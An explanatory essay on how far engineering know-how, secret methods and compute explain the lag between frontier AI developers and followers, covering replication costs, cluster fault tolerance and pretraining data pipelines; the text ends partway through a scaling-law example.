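# How far engineering know-how and hidden methods limit the copying of frontier AI

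## What copying a frontier model involves

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power ("compute"), data and staff, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. When one company shows that a model can do something new, others usually reach the same ability later and at lower cost. The first developer to reach it is the leader, a developer that then tries to match it is a follower, and the time between the two is the lag. How much a follower saves affects how long a technical lead lasts, and whether secrecy about methods or export controls on AI chips does more to preserve it.

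### The stages, and what outsiders can see of them

Building a model starts with a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, joined by a fast network and all working on one calculation. Keeping the cluster productive takes considerable work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small open model, describes late-night debugging, a software bug that quietly spoiled training, and a run that engineers restarted after a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Outsiders rarely learn much about this stage. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language-model releases with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that only two met its standard for reporting the compute used in the final run.

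Next, developers prepare the training data by gathering text and code, filtering out poor material, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each kind to include. Twenty-seven of the 41 releases were open-weight models in the narrow sense, meaning the developer published the weights but little of the code or data behind them. Developers stated how much data they had used for 23 of the 27, but they did not give an adequate breakdown by subject or release the training code for any of the 27. Nobody can read the data directly from the weights, although researchers have recovered some individual training examples from models' outputs.

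In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Outsiders have to estimate even the size of a closed model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI guesses from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer parameters than their full-sized counterparts.

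Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical order for an open model. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). Finally, it tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well (reinforcement learning, or RL). Users see the model's replies, but not the examples, preferences or scoring rules used to train it.

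Agent training applies RL to long tasks that need tools, such as fixing a bug in a large program. It requires RL environments, each with a task, the tools and setting for attempting it, and a grader that scores the attempt. A customer can watch an agent edit files and run tests but cannot tell which practice tasks produced that behaviour or what the graders rewarded.

Developers largely choose how much of this stays hidden. Instella's developers released saved copies of the model from every major stage, along with the data mixtures and training code. The best-known companies publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 criteria. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from changes to the criteria and the set of companies. Training data and training compute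 were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The leading companies also keep internal models more capable than anything they sell, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outsiders see nothing of those models.

### Why followers usually pay less

A follower saves money partly because it knows the goal is reachable. The leader has to test many plausible ideas, some of which lead nowhere, while the follower can concentrate on the kind that evidently worked. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a sociologist's study of how scientists repeat one another's work, Collins (2001) reports a physicist's remark about an unreliable helium–neon laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke that barrier after Roger Bannister did. A small academic team came close to reproducing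 AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

Followers also learn part of the leader's method by training on its outputs, reading its papers and hiring its former staff. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds rumour and the study of a model's behaviour. Open weights give followers a working design to start from. Hugging Face notes that Alibaba's Qwen team began with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2 grew out of DeepSeek-V3. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) argues that such sharing could lower costs across China's AI industry, where the leading developers all publish their weights.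 Lambert had earlier estimated, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come near the best open models.

### Three obstacles to copying

Three different things can stand between a follower and the rest of the method, and discussions of AI often run them together.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. In Collins's example, a group at Moscow State University reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time, with a quality factor (the usual measure of this) of up to 400 million. Western laboratories could not get above about 50 million. Much of the skill was in hanging the crystal from a thread without losing energy through the support. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Afterwards the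 team tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left behind, and none worked. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of joint work they measured a quality factor above 100 million. A member of the team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. Lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the earlier failure, because the crystal he had left turned out to be poorer than he had thought.

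Practice removes this obstacle, and does so faster beside an expert. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes solitary trial and error as an inefficient substitute for a mentor, and cites a study in which young software engineers who had sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code. In its playbook, Hugging Face calls model training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains one every year. Skill also becomes less scarce once somebody builds it into software. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which suggests that open software already contains much of the skill that pretraining used to require.

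Secret knowledge is knowledge that has been or could be written down, but that its owner withholds. The recipe for a training corpus is an example. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, but its reports on later versions describe the data only in broader terms, according to Islam and Zaman. Disclosure removes the obstacle at once. The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, offer every training dataset for download and list the versions and licences, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A leak has the same effect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that ideas about method are often compact enough to escape in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Collins counts deliberate concealment as one kind of tacit knowledge, since a laboratory visit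 can overcome it too. For AI it is better to separate secrets from skill, because a follower can obtain a secret by hiring or stealing but can acquire skill only as fast as people learn it.

An unobservable method is a way of building a model that nobody can work out from the model's outputs. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI models, found that GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 on Claude's answers, or GLM-5 may have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web. Because both explanations fit the same behavior, Denain and Wu put little weight on the finding. Sharper statistical tests, more outputs to run them on, or access to the weights would remove this obstacle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can learn some of the techniques behind a model from its weights.

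A method holds a follower back only if the leader keeps it secret and outsiders cannot infer it. The need for tacit skill is an obstacle even when everything is public. For example, Megatron-LM, one of the main programs for training very large models, is free to download, but Hugging Face rates it as hard for beginners.

### The replication discount

The replication discount is the share of the leader's cost that a follower avoids when it reaches the same capability:

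replication discount = 1 − (follower's cost ÷ leader's cost)

Suppose a leader spends 60 units on experiments, 25 on engineering and data, and 15 on the final training run. Follower A can skip 80% of the experiments because it can identify the right ideas from papers and model outputs. Follower B can skip only 30%. Both spend as much as the leader on engineering, data and the final run.

| | Leader | Follower A | Follower B |
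|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 60 | 12 | 42 |
| Engineering and data | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Final run | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 82 |
| Replication discount | | 48% | 18% |

Each tenth of the experiments that a follower skips adds six percentage points to its discount, so a discount above 60% also requires savings on engineering, data or the final run. An inexperienced team may instead spend more than the leader on these. If it spends 40 on engineering and data where the leader spent 25, follower A pays 67 and its discount falls to 33%, while follower B pays 97 and saves only 3%. The small share for the final run is realistic, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

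A follower's measured savings also reflect general progress, not only copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A follower that starts a year after the leader might therefore need only about a third of the compute, with little of that saving coming from copying.

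### The two rival claims

The claim that copying saves less than it seems to has four premises.

1. Most of the cost of a frontier model goes on finding out what works and on making it work at scale. The final run is a minor part.
2. Seeing that a capability exists, and studying outputs, papers and open models, spares a follower only the experiments whose results show up there.
3. Much of what remains is tacit skill, or method that is both secret and unobservable.
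4. A follower has to acquire that remainder through its own experiments and failed runs, however many chips it has.

If all four premises hold, the discount is much smaller than the leader's spending on experiments would suggest, and the leader can stay ahead even if the follower buys more chips. Some quantitative evidence supports the first premise, at least for compute. The third has much less direct evidence, although the argument depends mostly on it.

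The opposing view is that compute explains most of the lag, because methods spread fast and followers lack chips. In an essay on competition with China that also defends US export controls, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Epoch AI takes a similar view of companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Copying helps them, but the leaders copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader moved on.

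*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how well a model's training compute, release period and developer predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Company effects, the closest measure of know-how in the data, explained 14–18% of the differences between models. Know-how mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, and company technique contributed about as much to such gains as progress shared across the field.

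These figures are weaker evidence about copying than they appear. The three researchers calculated compute from each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the experiments that a follower hopes to skip. Their data also include only finished and released models. A company that completes a very large training run has already solved the engineering problems involved, so the regression may attribute to compute some of the effect of engineering skill.

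The post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also argues against large secrets by noting that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. But a large shortage of compute should have left the open models further behind too, so the small gap also counts against the importance of compute.

The two claims also don't strictly exclude each other. Epoch AI attributes the lag mainly to chips and doubts that copying saves followers enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute, but that is consistent with copying saving them a little. The claims differ most in what they predict for a follower that suddenly has as many chips as the leader. If compute explains the lag, that follower should catch up in little more than the time it takes to train a model. If know-how explains it, the follower should stay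 behind while its staff learn to use the machines, and many of its first large runs should fail or waste much of the hardware.

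## Keeping a large training cluster running

A follower that buys as many chips as the leader still has to make them work together for weeks at a time. The usual measure of this is goodput, the share of a cluster's running time that produces lasting training progress. If know-how explains the follower's lag, its goodput should be low at first.

### How one chip stalls thousands

Most developers pretrain large models synchronously, with all the chips moving in lockstep. A single step goes as follows.

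1. The system divides a batch of text among replicas. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one copy of the model, because a frontier model is too large for one chip.
2. Each replica predicts its text token by token and measures its errors.
3. Each replica works backwards from the errors to a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to adjust every weight.
4. The replicas exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
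5. Every replica applies the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical, and the next step begins.

No replica can finish exchanging gradients until all the others have sent theirs. One slow chip therefore slows all the others, and one failed chip stops them. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a ten-minute stall wastes nearly 17,000 chip-hours.

*MegaScale* (2024) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained on more than 10,000 GPUs (the most common training chips). It reports that about 0.5% of machines ran much slower than the others, although standard tests of single chips found nothing wrong. Engineers located these machines, called stragglers, by timing key pieces of code on every machine. If stragglers turn up at random at that rate, a 32-machine job has about a 15% chance of including one, and a 1,500-machine job is almost certain to. A team that has trained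 only on small clusters may never have had to look for them.

Network links also fail, and many "flap", dropping out and soon coming back. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a single network fault used to crash many training jobs, or stall them for several seconds while the network computed new routes.

### What failures cost

Developers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, copies of the model and its training state from which a job can restart. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while infrequent ones mean that each failure destroys more work. Let C be the time that training pauses for a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Then, roughly,

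share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every T hours, each save pauses training for C hours, and the cluster fails on average once every M hours. The run spends a fraction C/T of its time saving. It loses another T/(2M) to repeating work, since a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. The total loss is smallest when these two fractions are equal, at T = √(2CM), and is then √(2C/M).

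If every chip fails at the same steady rate, the cluster's mean time between failures, M, is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A cluster with four times as many chips then fails four times as often and, even with the best checkpoint interval, loses twice the share of its time.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs. Planned maintenance and configuration changes caused 47 of them, and the other 419 came about once every 3.1 hours. The table applies the formula to that rate and to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same rate per GPU.

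| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 186 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best interval, one-minute checkpoints | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost, one-minute checkpoints | 10% | 26% |
| Time lost, ten-second checkpoints | 4% | 10% |
| Further loss if each restart takes ten minutes | 5% | 33% |

Meta reported spending more than 90% of the time on useful training. One-minute pauses for checkpoints would have used up the other 10% and left no time for restarts, so its pauses were presumably shorter. With ten-second pauses, the formula allows restarts of about ten minutes each. Meta's engineers had shortened both checkpointing and start-up, and only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work.

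Checkpoint pauses have since almost disappeared. In ByteDance's MegaScale system, the chips copy their state to the host computer's memory within several seconds and resume training while a background process writes the copy to storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that saves a checkpoint at every step, with pauses of at most 0.04 seconds.

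Restarts are harder to shorten, and some parts take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) timed each part at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Finding a replacement machine took up to five minutes, unless the job kept spares. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, against the usual 20 seconds. The whole process took up to ten minutes, even after much work to speed it up.

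### What companies have disclosed

Meta has published figures for four cluster sizes. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, an earlier open model, records more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues give figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and an estimate for 100,000. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the time between interruptions gives a measure of reliability that accounts for cluster size.

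| Meta cluster | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | at most 8.4 hours | at most 8,300 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| About 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The row for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server, and the teams did not all count the same kinds of event. Even so, the differences are large. Reliability per chip improved about tenfold between OPT and the 32,000-GPU job, then fell by nearly two-thirds at 100,000 GPUs. If failures had risen only in line with size, the largest cluster would have failed about every 50 minutes, but it failed more often. Failures rise in proportion to chip count when the chips are of equal quality and the systems are similar, which may not be true of a much larger cluster.

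Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, a cluster would spend only 44% of its time training. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192, spread over four buildings, so that they could restart one replica at a time. When a chip fails, its replica drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which it matches the others. In a test, this cut the stall to about three minutes, which raises the calculated training time to 80%. That figure is a projection, because Meta ran the full-scale test only once, and briefly. The team had to use 256 GPUs to check that missing replicas did not harm the model.

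Google reported a similar method earlier. According to *Gemini* (2023), it kept extra copies of its first Gemini model in the chips' memory and recovered from those instead of from storage. This helped raise goodput, the share of time spent computing useful new steps, from 85% to 97% on its largest job. While training Gemini 2.5, Google had hardware failures several times an hour. After each one, the system continued with fewer chips at about 97% of full speed, and lost tens of seconds instead of the ten minutes or more it had lost before. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that 93.4% of the time was spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks made while debugging the model, so goodput by the 2023 definition was about 89%.

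Google thus seems to have coped with a failure rate at which Meta would have lost more than half its time. Google credits the design of its in-house software, Pathways, in which one program directs every chip. Salpekar and colleagues point out that Google announced it could keep running with fewer chips but gave few details. Meta could learn from the announcement that the problem was solvable, but it still had to develop its own solution.

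ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached the same 97% as Google's first Gemini run. A job of that size fails far less often than one on 100,000 chips, but Wan and colleagues found that jobs that hung or slowed down without an error message wasted the most time. One such hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

OpenAI has given a looser account of GPT-4.5, the large model it trained after GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, an engineer's annotated notes on an OpenAI podcast, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian. The team trained across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. Its older system would have been "at the edge of what we could keep up with", and he wanted better fault tolerance before another tenfold increase in scale. Even after several very large trial runs, the estimated time to completion began at about two years, then fell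 as engineers fixed problems during the run. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, another summary, quotes a team member saying that launches almost always begin with many unresolved issues. Neither summary gives a failure count or a goodput figure.

Tootoonchian also wanted the network to work around its own faults, and he co-wrote *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which describes how OpenAI achieved this. The new protocol, MRC, spreads each transfer over hundreds of routes and abandons any route that loses data. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty part made four links flap, and training slowed by about a quarter for a minute but did not crash. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four switches without disrupting training. Some faults still crash a job, such as flapping in the optical part on a GPU's own network card.

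Nearly all these figures come from the operators themselves and describe runs that succeeded, so they probably overstate how well a first-time team would do. They are also incomplete. For example, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) notes that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported a run on more than 50,000 domestic chips without a rollback but did not disclose its failure rate or lost time.

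### Silent data corruption

Most hardware faults produce an error message or a crash. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number with no warning. GPUs contain circuits that catch many errors, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-centre GPU, found that faults elsewhere on the chip can still corrupt results. Synchronous training spreads the damage, because a wrong gradient from one replica enters the average that all replicas apply. Some errors fade as training continues, but others stay in the model. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), engineers may notice nothing until progress stalls much later, or the only sign may be a slightly worse model.

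Silent corruption is rare in any one chip but routine in a large cluster. Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, or one every nine days, and Google expected one every week or two while training its first Gemini model. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which machine held those weights, then wrote a tool that repeats the same calculation on each server and looks for results that differ.

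ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one such fault, and Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of cases. Google has improved most at finding these faults. Finding the faulty machine could take many hours on its earlier large runs, but during the Gemini 2.5 run the system usually found it within minutes by immediately repeating any step with suspicious measurements and comparing results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real corruption.

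Researchers outside the large companies have published a similar remedy. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step. The researchers tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, less than a thousandth the size of the one Meta was training. A follower could take the idea from the paper but would have to find out for itself which alarms to act on in a large cluster.

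### Which fixes a follower can copy

Papers, open software and purchased equipment now partly solve each of these problems. The right-hand column below lists what operators learned only from running their own machines.

| Problem | What a follower can read, download or buy | What operators learned by running the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The interval formula; saving to memory first | How often their own machines fail |
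| Restarts | Spare machines; restarting one replica | Hidden delays, such as a power control that added 45 seconds |
| Network faults | The MRC specification, and network cards that support it | Which broken links they can leave in service |
| Stragglers | Recording tools built into PyTorch, the common training software | Which machines are slow, and why |
| Silent corruption | Repeating suspect steps; comparing identical calculations | Which alarms are real, and which machines vendor tests miss |

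Methods for recovering from hardware failures have spread to small teams. *L4* (2025) reports that when the BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open model, on 384 GPUs, each hardware failure lost about 1.5 hours of work and took another 5 to 10 hours to recover from. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training the later K2 model used 480 GPUs in 60 servers and kept four spare servers. After a failure, they swapped in a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

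A lab can have the published methods for surviving a crash without knowing which to use. Until recently, nobody had compared these methods on the same hardware. *FailBench* (2026) tested eight of them with seven ways of dividing up a training job, and its test software and results are public.

Clusters also waste capacity when chips are busy but work slowly. On 12,288 GPUs, ByteDance's MegaScale software achieved 55% of the chips' theoretical speed, against 41% for Megatron-LM, the open program it started from. That is a third more training from the same hardware, a larger gain than raising goodput from 90% to 97%. In two later ByteDance runs, engineers kept tuning the code during training. Speed rose 1.25-fold for a conventional dense model and 1.58-fold for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Wan and colleagues explain that the wider community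 had already optimised dense models, while the mixture-of-experts model needed many custom changes. Developers therefore have more room to improve on open software when the model design is newer.

### Is scale itself the teacher?

Many engineers believe that people can learn to run a very large cluster only by running one. Tootoonchian thinks OpenAI sees types of failure that the hardware makers have never seen, according to a summary of the GPT-4.5 podcast by Timewell, a Japanese consultancy. ByteDance's engineers found that some errors in new code do not show up in small tests. Meta's full-scale trial exposed the 45-second power-control delay and a software bug that added another 45 seconds.

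In the same Meta project, however, engineers found and fixed one problem of scale before the GPUs arrived. They built an emulator that ran the training software on ordinary processors, leaving out the heavy calculations. In the emulator, the step in which replicas agree on which of them are healthy took nine seconds at a scale of 100,000. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster. A team can therefore learn some lessons of scale without a large GPU cluster, as long as they concern coordinating software. The emulator could not reveal faults in GPU code or, evidently, in the power controls.

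Operators with less experience of frontier models have also done well on clusters of moderate size. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives an effective uptime of 99% on thousands of GPUs, after the developers had excluded unreliable machines in advance. Their task was easier than the leaders' because, at Llama 3's failure rate, a 4,000-GPU job would fail only about twice a day. The result shows that published methods and careful screening are enough at that size, but it is weak evidence about clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

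Experience also goes out of date. Faulty GPU processors were the main cause of interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Meta's later work reduced them to the fourth-largest cause. But in the next version of the cluster, failures of devices attached through PCIe, the connection inside each server, rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%, partly because of a bug in the storage drives' firmware. The leader must therefore rebuild part of its advantage with each generation of hardware. A follower that buys a generation later may avoid some of the trouble, since Wan and colleagues expect ByteDance's workarounds to matter less as the manufacturers' diagnostic tools mature.

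The evidence fits a modest version of the claim that know-how limits copying. Very large clusters expose faults that don't show up in smaller ones, and the first engineers to run them have to work out what is wrong. Once they understand a fault, they can often build the fix into software or equipment. OpenAI used its experience with three generations of its own supercomputers to design MRC, then published the specification for anyone to use. Followers can adopt such fixes, but they still have to learn the faults of their own machines.

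The cost of this lost time can be roughly estimated from the earlier example, in which the leader spends 100 units, 15 of them on the final training run, and follower A spends 52, a replication discount of 48%. If the leader loses 10% of its time on the final run and the follower loses 26%, the follower's run costs 18 units and its discount falls to 45%. If instead the leader keeps 80% of its time and the follower only 44%, as in Meta's two calculations for 100,000 GPUs, the follower's run costs 27 units and its discount falls to 36%. In that second case, a run that takes the leader three months would take the follower about five and a half with the same number of chips.

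## Data pipelines and the pretraining recipe

A cluster that loses little time still produces a weak model if the training text is poor. Developers call the combination of data, model design and training settings the pretraining recipe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs and settings cut it 3.7-fold. Any follower can get these gains, since the study used only public material. But a follower may lack what the leading laboratories have learned about data since then, and most of the choices in a data pipeline cannot be recovered from the finished model.

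### From web crawl to training text

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a pipeline. It describes every step for the Olmo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. An earlier project, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), ran controlled tests of some of the same steps. Its 416 experiments varied only the data and held the model and training settings fixed at each scale.

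The Olmo team kept about one in 80 of the web documents it started with.

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 billion |
| Rules against spam, very short pages and other languages | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality filtering and mixing | 3.2 billion |

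Most open projects start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they differ mainly in what they add. The Olmo team listed scientific and educational sites by hand, crawled them for almost nine months and kept the best 2.8% of the pages. In a small test, this text, compared with ordinary web text, raised scores by about two points each on science questions, other knowledge questions and maths. Nobody could reconstruct the list of sites from the model's answers.

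Text extraction separates the article on a web page from its menus and code. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, which most open datasets used at the time of DataComp-LM. When Li and colleagues replaced this text with the output of either of two better extraction programs, the average test score rose by at least 2.5 points. The two programs gave similar results, but one ran eight times faster.

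Deduplication removes repeated text. The algorithm seems to matter little, since two quite different ones gave results within 0.2 points of each other in DataComp-LM. The number of copies kept matters more. The Olmo team first removed almost all repetition, then repeated the best documents up to seven times. When the team had to build a dataset a quarter the size of its pool, including several copies of the top 5% worked better than including the best quarter once.

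That method uses a classifier, a small program that learns from examples of good and bad text, to score the quality of each document. To compare classifiers, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 280 billion tokens, using about 7,300 GPU-hours per run. The models scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, depending on the details of the filter. The best classifier was one of the simplest and looked only at single words and adjacent pairs. It still needed carefully chosen examples, but human judgements of quality helped little, unlike in post-training, where developers pay experts to write and grade answers. The Olmo team later followed the same approach and took some of its good examples from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, a source that a follower would be unlikely to guess from a model's behaviour.

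Next comes mixing, or deciding how much of each kind of text to include. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and chose the proportions by experiment:

1. Train a swarm of tiny models, each with 30 million weights and a different mixture. The team used about five models for each category of text.
2. For each test task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

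The new mixture had a far larger share of science and software pages than the web does, and favoured Python over other programming languages. In a trial on models with a billion weights, it made results worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

Developers also use language models to rewrite scarce material. SwallowMath, a public dataset, consists of maths web pages that a Llama model had rewritten. Its licence did not suit Ai2, so the Olmo team ran the same prompt over the same kind of pages with Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and got slightly larger gains than with the original. The team had less success copying SwallowCode, a companion dataset of computer programs. With 5 billion tokens, the copy raised the score on a programming test by 5 points, against 10.3 for the original. It did better than the original only when the team used 12.5 billion tokens. Even with public prompts and source text,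 a capable team got about half the original's effect on its first comparison.

The last choice is the order of the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on Ai2's previous models, reports that training on a specialised mixture of data late in the run improved results considerably. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model therefore trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and worked reasoning, and finally on 100 billion that included many long documents. Mistakes at the late stage can have severe effects. When the team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model's score on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 49% to zero, because it kept printing the markers and the grading software could no longer read its answers. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the model scored 46%.

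### What a complete record contains

Ai2 published nearly everything that went into Olmo 3. By contrast, Li and colleagues call the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models coarse at best. *OLMo* (2024), Ai2's report on its first open model, says that data documentation often lacks the detail needed to reproduce a model. Islam and Zaman's audit found the same gaps in newer releases.

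| Part of the recipe | Published for Olmo 3 | Usual for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The 9-trillion-token pool, the 5.9-trillion-token mixture and a small sample for experiments | Total size and a general description |
| Processing | Code for deduplication, filtering and mixing, and prompts for rewriting | An outline of the steps |
| Training | Code, settings and logs | Some settings |
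| Weights | Saved copies from every stage | Final models |
| Experiments | Many results, including for rejected options | Mainly the choices that worked |
| Cost | Days and GPUs for each stage | Often a single dollar figure |

Even this record isn't perfect. The published mixtures are reconstructions of what the training run sampled, and Ettinger and colleagues give scores for only three of the five main candidate mixtures they tried late in training.

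The record makes it possible to estimate the cost of a copy. Training Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which costs about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure covers following a finished recipe, including crashes and repeated post-training runs, but almost none of the research behind it. A team that starts from Ai2's files can skip most of that research.

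Olmo 3 also counts against the idea that hidden data methods give a large advantage, at least for models of its size. The later version of its reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, comes close to Qwen 3 of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens, although Alibaba has not released Qwen 3's data. Olmo 3's base model, the version before post-training, compares less well with Qwen's. It scored 40 on a set of coding tests against 48 for Qwen 2.5, which is more than a year older, and 75 against 82 on science questions. Alibaba may know more about data than it has published, or it may have trained on more text.

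### Why small experiments are costly to repeat

The Olmo team chose data for the late stage by running ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a recipe and keep the rest fixed. To test a dataset, the team continued training a partly trained model on 10 billion tokens, usually half from that dataset and half from the web, and compared it with a copy that continued on web text alone. For maths alone, the team considered 25 sources, ran 80 of these tests and kept five sources. It then tested whole mixtures of 100 billion tokens in five rounds, and the average score rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the last.

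The team first needed tests that work on small models, which do no better than chance on many benchmarks. It collected 23,000 scores from 70 existing models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. It then removed the noisiest benchmarks, including sets of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to switch between answers. For the smallest models, it measured the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of whether they chose it.

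At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for their 7-billion-weight model, the 80 maths tests and five full rounds would take only about 47,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of what the 32-billion-weight model took. Most of the expense of finding a recipe at this size is therefore staff time, spent producing 25 candidates and working out why 20 of them were not worth including. A follower with the leader's notes would need to build only the other five.

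At the frontier the compute bill grows, because a recipe that wins in a small test can lose in a large one. Developers check for this by training models of several sizes and fitting a scaling law, a curve that predicts loss (the model's average prediction error) from compute. A common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is compute, a and b depend on the recipe, and the floor is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. Suppose recipe A has a = 1.00 and b = 0.10, recipe B has a = 1.10 and b = 0.12, and both have the same floor. The table gives the loss above that floor.

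| Compute, in multiples of the smallest test | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

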